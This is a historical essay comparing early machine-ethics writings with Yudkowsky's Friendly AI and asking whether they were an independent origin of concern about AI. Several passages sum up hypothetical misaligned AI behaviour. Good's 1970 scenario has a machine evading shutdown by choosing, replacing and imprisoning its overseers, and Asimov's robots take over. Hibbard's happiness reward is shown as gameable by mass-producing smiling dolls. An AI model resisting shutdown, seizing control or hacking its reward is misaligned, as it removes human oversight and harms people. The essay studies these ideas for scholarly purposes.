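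Some of these statements are better evidence of Allen's motives in 2000 than others. The story of the list and the invitation is fairly credible, because it concerns simple events and makes him look less far-sighted than he could have claimed to be. His opinion of the Singularity is weaker evidence. By 2011 the idea was well known enough for him to dispute it in an essay he shared with the *New York Times*, but he may not have given it much thought in 2000. He could have written the same article whether he had rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion or never considered it. He also wasn't speaking for Varner or Zinser.

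In *Why Machine Ethics?*, which appeared closer in time to the 2000 article, Allen and colleagues wrote "we're not futurists" and denied that advanced robots would enslave or exterminate people. They were interested in the small steps that existing technology was already taking. This fits the reasons in the 2000 article, so fear of superintelligence was quite likely not among Allen's motives when he wrote it.

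### Whether any of them feared losing control

The singularitarians had a much larger fear, that people might not survive the Singularity. Friendly AI was a proposal for guiding events so that they would. *Just Another Artifact*, a 1998 paper by Joanna Bryson and Phil Kime of the University of Edinburgh, quotes the abstract of an October 1994 lecture at MIT in which Vinge asked whether people could avoid the Singularity and, if not, whether events could "be guided so that we may survive".

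Waldrop expected machines to become more intelligent, but his argument does not involve machines that redesign themselves. Allen, Varner and Zinser were concerned about machines that act without supervision, and even considered machines that do harm deliberately, but a machine can do either without being more intelligent than people.

Gips doubted that people would like a world of robot saints. He worried that the robots might do just what their makers had intended and that people might then regret it. He was not imagining robots that turned against their makers. He also did not discuss another possible problem, that people might find it hard to call back thousands of robots that believed they were doing good.

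Clarke came closest to the singularitarian fear in discussing Asimov's fiction. In the later stories, robots stretch the words "human" and "humanity" to include themselves, and eventually to mean only themselves. A law against harming humanity would then protect only robots. Clarke wrote that Asimov's robot takeover differed from earlier ones only in that "force would be unnecessary".

He also took one danger of this kind seriously outside fiction. He suggested that some concepts may be so central to being human that trying to put them into computers could undermine humanity's ability to control its own fate, and he referred readers to Weizenbaum for the full argument. But he called these issues increasingly speculative and said that some belonged more to metaphysics than to current technology. The danger he described also comes from what people hand over to machines rather than from what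 a machine might turn itself into, which was Yudkowsky's concern.

### Misplaced identification with machines

Bryson and Kime thought fears of a machine takeover revealed more about people than about machines. They describe a workshop at Tufts University in March 1995, where scientists and journalists discussed a future in which machines would make all the critical decisions and inevitably conclude that humanity was not worth supporting. The roboticist Rodney Brooks was called "conservative" for suggesting this might not happen.

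Bryson and Kime argue that such fears come from identifying with machines. People feel moral obligations mainly towards those they identify with, such as their families and neighbours. To set themselves apart from animals, people have come to treat language, mathematics and reason as the essence of being human. Computers display some of these abilities, so people identify with computers and expect an intelligent machine to have other human traits too, especially a desire for power. But a chess program can beat almost anyone without representing power or human society, and nobody thinks that a calculator wants anything. The same mistake produces exaggerated hopes, such as that machines will carry human culture on to the end of the universe.

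Clarke also cited studies that found people identified with computers to a surprising degree, and he wanted systems to keep reminding users of the systems' limits. Bryson and Kime preferred to give people more direct experience of AI. They suggested that schoolchildren could build AI "portraits" of themselves, which might talk like them and even play with their friends' portraits. The children would learn that a portrait is not a friend, just as they know that a painting is not one.

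Bryson and Kime thought the real dangers of AI were the same as those of factories, weapons or advertising, which the people in control may misuse through carelessness or malice. Their example of responsible use was credit card companies, where a program flags an unusual purchase and an employee phones the customer to check. Allen had a less reassuring experience in California, where his card stopped working before he had spoken to anyone and he had to make the call himself. An employee still had the final say, but only after the computer's decision had taken effect.

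Bryson and Kime's explanation works well against the idea that an intelligent machine must be ambitious. It doesn't show that machines will stay under control, because a machine can cause trouble without wanting power. Their own example is a computer worm of the 1980s that disabled machines around the world. Its author designed it to move from one processor to another, but a programming mistake made it copy itself until each machine was practically useless. They are right that the worm no more intended this than a bomb intends to destroy a city, but it still did great damage that its author had not planned.

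Bryson and Kime also wrote, "There is no Singularity." They thought the future looks terrifying because people compare it directly with the present and leave out the years of gradual change in between, when society can adapt. This is a good reason to be suspicious of visions in which everything changes overnight, but it is less convincing about a machine that rapidly improves itself, which might not leave society enough time to adapt. Bryson and Kime did not argue that such a machine was impossible. They described computer programs as artifacts that people design and control, whereas Yudkowsky was planning for a program that people could no longer control.

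## Whether these writings are an independent origin of concern about AI

Calling the four writings an independent origin of concern about AI could mean that they came before the singularitarians took up the subject, that their authors did not borrow from singularitarians, that their authors worried about the same danger as singularitarians, or that the writings started research that other people carried on.

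An idea can be independent without being first. Leibniz developed the calculus after Newton but, as far as historians can tell, did not take it from him. An idea can also be first without founding a field. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, but genetics only developed as a field after other botanists reached similar results in 1900. Each of these claims about the four writings therefore needs its own evidence.

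| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| They came earlier | Dated articles, talks and messages | An older singularitarian text on the same point |
| They did not draw on singularitarians | Dates that rule it out, or an author's credible account of where the idea came from | A citation, an acknowledgement or a known contact |
| They had the same concern | The same danger, in the same kind of machine | Remedies that would fail for the other group's machine |
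| They founded a lasting field | Later researchers who cite them and build on them | Later researchers who start afresh |

### The chronology of Friendly AI

Yudkowsky was 17 when he began publishing on the subject. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced two new web pages, including "Staring Into The Singularity". He said it would convey how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans are, and it offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He did not mention any need to make those beings benevolent. The announcement is too short to prove that he had never thought of it, but he clearly wanted to promote speed.

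The surviving essay is a worse guide to Yudkowsky's views in 1996 than the announcement, because the oldest version that a commenter on *timeline of major eliezer yudkowsky publications* could find was one he had updated in 2000. The Singularity Institute existed by then, and the essay's mention of it puzzled a reader in the same comments.

Yudkowsky had also said in the announcement that it was futile to discuss life after the Singularity, but he made "educated guesses" about it in *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998). He based them on *Coding a Transhuman AI*, his long document on building a machine smarter than people. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) then proposed an institution to bring the Singularity about. Friendly AI first went online as an unfinished section of *Coding a Transhuman AI* and became a separate document four months later. His plan for making AI benevolent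 therefore seems to have grown out of a project to build AI.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 November 1996 | Yudkowsky announces "Staring Into The Singularity" |
| 1998 | He publishes *Singularity Analysis* |
| 1999 | He proposes an institution in *The Plan to Singularity* |
| July 2000 | The Singularity Institute comes into being |
| September 2000 | The name "Friendly AI" is in use |
| 16 January 2001 | The unfinished section on Friendly AI goes online |
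| 18 April 2001 | A draft of *Creating Friendly AI* circulates for comment |
| 18 May 2001 | Yudkowsky splits it off from *Coding a Transhuman AI* |
| 15 June 2001 | Version 1.0 appears |

Waldrop, Gips and Clarke had all published by 1995, before Friendly AI, but concern about superhuman machines is older than their work. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline that Luke Muehlhauser compiled while he ran the Singularity Institute, quotes Good on the subject from 1959, 28 years before Waldrop's article. Good expected machines to design better machines, leading to either a Utopia or human extinction, and thought the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

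The article by Allen, Varner and Zinser was probably finished by the middle of 2000, a few months before the earliest record of the name "Friendly AI". Hall's *Ethics for Machines*, which cites an issue of *New Scientist* dated 13 May 2000, lists the article as "forthcoming". Both sides must already have been thinking about the subject for some time, so a lead of a few months is very weak evidence of who had the idea first.

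### What a missing citation shows

Waldrop, Gips and Clarke wrote too early to have borrowed from Yudkowsky. He could have borrowed from them, but none of the four writings is among the 20 works in the reference list of *Creating Friendly AI*.

Their absence from the reference list is weak evidence, partly because the list is so short. It has only 20 works for a document of nearly 280 pages, and six of those are fiction. Good and Vinge are missing too, although the machine that improves itself far past the human level is essentially Good's idea, and the Singularity in the institute's name is Vinge's. One of Vinge's novels does appear among the recommended reading. If Yudkowsky could leave out two people whose ideas he plainly used, he could also have left out Gips. The list also includes an article from 2002 and a web page last consulted in 2012, so someone revised it after 2001.

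A rough calculation shows how much the habit of citing matters. Suppose a historian starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that Yudkowsky drew on Gips, and that if he did, there was only a 30% chance he would cite him. After finding no citation, the historian should lower the 20% to:

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%

In a journal that expects full references, an author who had drawn on Gips might cite him 90% of the time. The absence of a citation would then lower the chance that the author had drawn on him to about 2%. People also pick up ideas in conversation, or from someone who has read the original, and then have nothing to cite.

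The date of the 2000 article is weaker evidence of independence, because Vinge's forecast had been available for seven years. The best evidence is Allen's recollection that he took the question from a list of topics where philosophers could help AI. He knew some singularitarian writing by 2006, when he and his colleagues cited books by the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec for the view that AI research would create new forms of sentient intelligence. They added that many people disagreed, and that they were divided over whether a computer could have a mind. They cited the books as examples of an opinion, not as a reason for doing machine ethics, and one came out in 2005, five years after the article.

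### Asimov and Good as common sources

People can also reach similar ideas without reading one another because they have all read the same earlier writer, and Asimov is the obvious case. In his article, Clarke analysed the story "Little Lost Robot", the only work by Asimov in Yudkowsky's reference list.

Gips and Yudkowsky complained about the Three Laws in similar words. Gips called them "laws for slaves". Yudkowsky denied that Friendliness was an artificial "slave mentality" and gave Martin Luther King as an example of the kind of mind he was aiming for. But anyone who thinks of Asimov's robots as persons is likely to notice that they are slaves, so the two could have made the comparison independently. Their concerns also differed. Gips hoped for robots that would behave as equals, while Yudkowsky thought that rules forced on an AI against its own wishes would not hold.

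Good is a more interesting common source, because he wrote about both ultraintelligent machines and ethical ones. In a 1970 passage quoted by lukeprog, Good explained why people could not count on switching off an ultraintelligent machine. It could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots, have its opponents ridiculed, and if necessary have them imprisoned or executed. He concluded that people had to watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians. By 1982 he was asking how a machine could work out ethics for itself.

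The four early writings make their case without an intelligence explosion, which is Good's most distinctive idea and the one that mattered most to Yudkowsky. If writers on both sides had drawn on Good, machine ethics and Friendly AI would be two branches of one tradition, but any early machine ethics writer who did draw on him left that idea out.

People can also credit an idea to someone without a text that anyone can check. Hall discusses a "Meta-Golden Rule", the principle that people should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. Vinge had attributed it to Good, but Hall reports that nobody could find it in Good's writings and suggests crediting Vinge instead. A historian who relied on reference lists would have trouble tracing this rule, which is one of the few moral principles of the time that someone seems to have devised with superhuman machines in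 mind.

### Hall and the two circles

By 2000 the two groups had at least one reader in common: Hall, a computer scientist who also wrote about nanotechnology. He cited Gips, Khan, and Allen, Varner and Zinser. He also cited Good, Vinge, Kurzweil, Moravec and Greg Burch's essay on "Extropian Ethics". (Extropians were futurists who wanted to use technology to overcome human limits.) He thanked Burch and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler for comments on a draft. Drexler's praise also appears at the front of *Creating Friendly AI*.

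Kurzweil's website republished Hall's essay in 2001. In May of that year it also published *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to Yudkowsky's theory. Yudkowsky knew of Hall's essay by then or soon afterwards, because he named it as one of only two web texts "specifically about Friendly AI". The other was a criticism of Hall's essay by Peter Voss. Hall's bibliography listed Gips and the article of 2000, so it could have led Yudkowsky to the machine ethics literature, but there is no sign that he followed up these references.

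Hall expected computers to become as intelligent as people and, not long afterwards, much more so. He wanted to give machines an ethics that would be as valuable to them as to people, rather than instructions that forced them to favour people. He argued that a machine smarter than its makers would find a loophole in such instructions, reinterpret them or reprogram itself. It would also design its own successors, and would have no reason to pass on a rule that served only humans.

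To say what such an ethics might be, he offered a theory of where human morality comes from, in roughly four steps:

1. People have an inborn capacity to learn moral codes, much as they have one for learning language.
2. A code makes people act against their own apparent interests, for example by keeping a promise that has become inconvenient.
3. Societies whose codes encourage cooperation tend to grow, win wars and attract imitators, so their codes spread.
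4. Codes can therefore contain lessons about long-term effects that none of the people who follow them understand.

Suppose villagers share a pasture, and a taboo forbids grazing on it in spring. Nobody remembers the reason for the taboo, and each family would gain by breaking it. But if the village drops it, there will be no grass left in August and the herd will be lost. Hall took such cases as a warning against redesigning morality from scratch, since the first thing people do is change the rules in their own favour.

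Hall thought intelligent machines would eventually develop consciences by the same process, but only after many machine societies had destroyed themselves, and he did not want to wait. He called building superhuman sociopaths "a blatantly stupid thing to do." He also thought people had a duty to create machines morally better than themselves, because such machines would take better care of everything people value.

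Hall's theory is better at explaining why machines would need to treat each other decently than why they would treat people that way. The taboo survives because villagers who break it hurt a village they depend on. A society of very capable machines might not depend on humans, so it could prosper under a code that protected only machines. Danielson's reciprocal cooperators had the same fault, since they exploited players that cooperated unconditionally. Hall dismissed theories "obviously rigged for our benefit" because ultraintelligent beings would discard them. He would have to show that concern for weaker creatures is not rigged in the same way, and his account of how codes spread does not show this by itself.

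Hall nevertheless combined the two concerns more fully than any earlier author. He used the phrase "machine ethics", complained that there had been "virtually no research" in it, and wanted that research because he expected machines to overtake people.

### How far the concerns matched

Yudkowsky dealt with some of the same problems as the early authors. Waldrop had warned that programmers build values into machines without intending to. The questions at the end of *Creating Friendly AI* include what happens if the programmers' "unconscious preconceptions" distort their definition of Friendliness. Yudkowsky replied that an AI would test its beliefs as it matured and correct the mistaken ones, and that it could examine its own code and remove any preconceptions in the program itself.

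Yudkowsky also separated values from beliefs about facts, as a reader of Carbonell's treaty example might. He imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, but they disagree about which side is safer. A Friendly AI in charge of traffic would direct cars to whichever side really had fewer accidents. A traffic controller is the kind of system Clarke had in mind.

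Waldrop and Yudkowsky proposed different remedies. Waldrop wanted people to work out a machine's values carefully in advance. Yudkowsky expected people to get some of them wrong and relied on the AI to correct them, which only a very capable machine could do. This works only if the AI already has the goal of getting its values right. A preconception that affected how the AI judged its own code could also go uncorrected.

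Clarke's remedies included audits and clear legal liability. Yudkowsky opposed regulation because he did not believe any law could both be objectively enforceable in court and guarantee a Friendly AI. He compared such a law to one requiring programmers to write well-organised code, which would produce code that merely looked well organised. Auditors can check that a payment system records every transaction, but checking whether a machine still has the goals its makers intended is much harder. Clarke's proposals suited the systems he was writing about, but would have done little to control the kind Yudkowsky had in mind.

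Both groups therefore asked how values get into machines and how to choose good values. Only the singularitarians treated what to do once people can no longer correct the machine as a central problem, though Clarke commented briefly on human control.

### Hibbard at the machine ethics symposium

The subjects came together again in 2005 at a symposium on machine ethics held by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005), submitted to the symposium, treats Vinge's singularity as a serious prospect. It cites Vinge, Kurzweil, Moravec and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but none of the four early writings.

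Hibbard thought that minds consist mainly of reinforcement learning processes, which repeat behaviour that has earned a reward. People have to accept the motives that evolution gave them, but they can choose what a machine is rewarded for. He proposed rewarding intelligent machines for the long-term happiness of all humans, as people themselves express it, and wanted the machines to give most weight to the least happy. He also wanted a public movement to regulate the motives of such machines, because a small group could otherwise use the machines to rule everyone else.

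Critics in online discussions had objected that a machine with these motives would manufacture huge numbers of smiling dolls. Hibbard called this absurd, because a superintelligent machine would be better than people at recognising humans and their happiness. But the machine could recognise them perfectly and still prefer the dolls. Suppose it earns a point for every smiling face, and the resources that would keep one person happy for a year would make 10,000 dolls. The dolls would earn it 10,000 times as many points, even though it can tell that they feel nothing. Yudkowsky's glossary already listed this type of fault as the "wirehead problem", in which an internal indicator of success becomes the AI's actual goal.

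Hibbard's answer works if the machine's reward depends on real happiness and expressions are only evidence of it. He added that machines must constantly relearn the distinctions their values depend on. But the machine needs some signal that it has drawn a distinction wrongly, and he did not explain what that signal would be.

Hibbard was more alert to another danger, that a machine might improve its results by killing people it could not make happy. To prevent this, he proposed that the machine keep counting the dead, at the lowest possible level of happiness. This creates a problem for his rule about helping the least happy first, because after a single death the least happy person is someone no machine can help. The machine could skip anyone beyond help, but then it would again have no reason to keep an inconsolable person alive. Hibbard noticed that inconsolable people could distort the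 rule, and hoped that a superintelligence would find nobody inconsolable.

His paper is good evidence that machine ethics in 2005 was open to concern about superintelligence. But he came to that concern through Vinge's line of thought, so the paper does little to show that it came from the writings of 1987 to 2000.

### How machine ethics became a field

The early authors do not seem to have thought of themselves as a group. In 1991, four years after Waldrop had called for a field of machine ethics, Gips described it as a "new field" that had only just begun. Later writers' use of the four is easier to trace.

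| Early writing | Hall, 2000 | Yudkowsky, 2001 | Hibbard, 2005 | Allen and colleagues, 2006 | Andersons' anthology, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waldrop | – | – | – | – | Not included |
| Gips | Cited | – | – | Cited | Included |
| Clarke | – | – | – | – | Included |
| Allen, Varner and Zinser | Cited | – | – | Cited | Cited, not included |

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, did most to organise the field. They published a first paper with Chris Armen in 2004, ran the 2005 symposium and edited a special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* in 2006. Contributors to the symposium were trying to program ethics, no longer just asking whether anyone could. In cases of informed consent, one system learned how to apply duties that could override each other. Another used a neural network to evaluate ethical decisions.

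Allen is the clearest personal link between the early writings and the later field. His article with Wallach and Smit appeared in the special issue, and in it they thank the Andersons for their encouragement. They also reuse the concepts of the artificial moral agent and the moral Turing test from the 2000 article. Allen and Wallach published a book on moral machines in 2009.

Anderson and Anderson's 2011 anthology reprinted two of the early texts. Gips's essay opens a part on ways to put ethics into machines, followed by Clarke on Asimov's laws. Hall appears twice, in the opening part and in the closing one on the future, and Allen appears with Wallach and Smit in a part on why machine ethics matters. The reprints show that the editors found Gips and Clarke useful by 2011, but not that either had inspired the programme. The evidence of influence is stronger for Gips, whom Hall and Allen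 had been citing for years.

Waldrop had no visible part in any of this. When the Andersons wrote for *AI Magazine* in 2007, they cited the 2000 article but not Waldrop, though the magazine had published him twenty years earlier. Contributors to LessWrong, a site that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, later quoted the 2000 article and, at length, Waldrop's passage on machine ethics. Friendly AI was well established by then, so they were rediscovering these writings.

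Michael Anderson may have learned the term "machine ethics" from Hall. If he did, the field's name, though not its programme, came from an essay about machines more powerful than people.

The Andersons kept their programme away from that subject. In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson recalls that when they had the idea, around the turn of the century, most people thought it belonged to science fiction. They therefore "purposefully limited the scope" to immediate, practical problems, hoping to convince some of the sceptics. They wanted to show that even fairly simple systems raise ethical issues, that a computer can represent ethics, and that ethical principles can guide what a machine does. He adds that if superintelligence arrives when people have given little thought to how it should treat them, they will probably have little say in the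 matter.

His account makes the two groups harder to compare, because a researcher who writes only about reminding patients to take their medicine may have no larger worry, or may have decided that mentioning one would put readers off. Allen's public doubts about the Singularity make it more likely that he had no larger worry. The Andersons chose their practical tone at least partly to persuade people.

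### Founders or many sources

Both fields have stories about their founders. The 2021 interview introduces the Andersons as the "inspirers and originators of Machine Ethics". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) describes Yudkowsky as "the foremost researcher on Friendly AI". His employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), published the book. An admiring interviewer and an employer are likely to be generous, and neither description mentions Waldrop or Good.

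There is still a good case for crediting founders. In 1970 Good proposed an association to consider what ultraintelligent machines would mean, and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. The Singularity Institute began work thirty years after his proposal. Waldrop asked for a theory and practice of machine ethics in 1987, and the symposium took place 18 years later. In both cases the idea was in print long before anyone organised an effort to pursue it. Somebody had to raise money, recruit researchers and persuade other projects to take part, and Yudkowsky listed that last task among his institute's aims.

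lukeprog made the opposite case, that such ideas develop gradually over decades as people pass them on and change them, and do not start with "a Few Great Men". His timeline begins in 1863 with Samuel Butler, who thought that machines would come to rule over people and wanted every one of them destroyed. It includes a story from 1947 in which robots that must guard men from harm end up lobotomising anyone who resists, and a prediction by Alan Turing in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. Guarini's history of machine ethics also goes back to Butler. When so many people arrive at a worry, it is probably not hard to reach for anyone who imagines very capable machines, and somebody else would quite likely have raised it if Yudkowsky had not.

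Counting names can overstate how many people came to this concern independently. Hall, Yudkowsky and Hibbard all wrote about the values of superhuman machines within about five years, but all three had taken the Singularity from Vinge, and Yudkowsky had Hall's essay on his reading list. They are better evidence of how far Vinge's idea had spread than of how easily people come to it unaided. Waldrop, Gips and Clarke are better evidence of an independent origin, because they cannot have got their concern with machine values from Yudkowsky's circle.

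None of those three is on lukeprog's timeline, although it runs to 1993. He was collecting new ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, and none of the three dealt with catastrophe. He did not apply this limit strictly, since he listed a philosopher's 1974 article, "Can robots be moral?", as further reading on how rules for machines can go wrong. Clarke's analysis of Asimov would have fitted there too, but its first half appeared only in the last month the timeline covers.

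Wei Dai, a reader, doubted that the timeline was worth the effort, since knowing who first had an idea does not help anyone decide what to do next. lukeprog replied that it could reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and help people estimate how often others reach the same conclusions independently. He had also hoped to find a good idea he had not seen elsewhere, but did not find one.

A complete history would also need records that are hard to get. The extropians had a mailing list from 1991, and lukeprog says its members proposed many ideas there that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others later developed in public. He thought the messages from before 1998 were private by agreement, but Wei Dai pointed out that the public archive went back to 1996. The archive still lacks the list's first five years, when Gips gave his talk and Clarke published his article.
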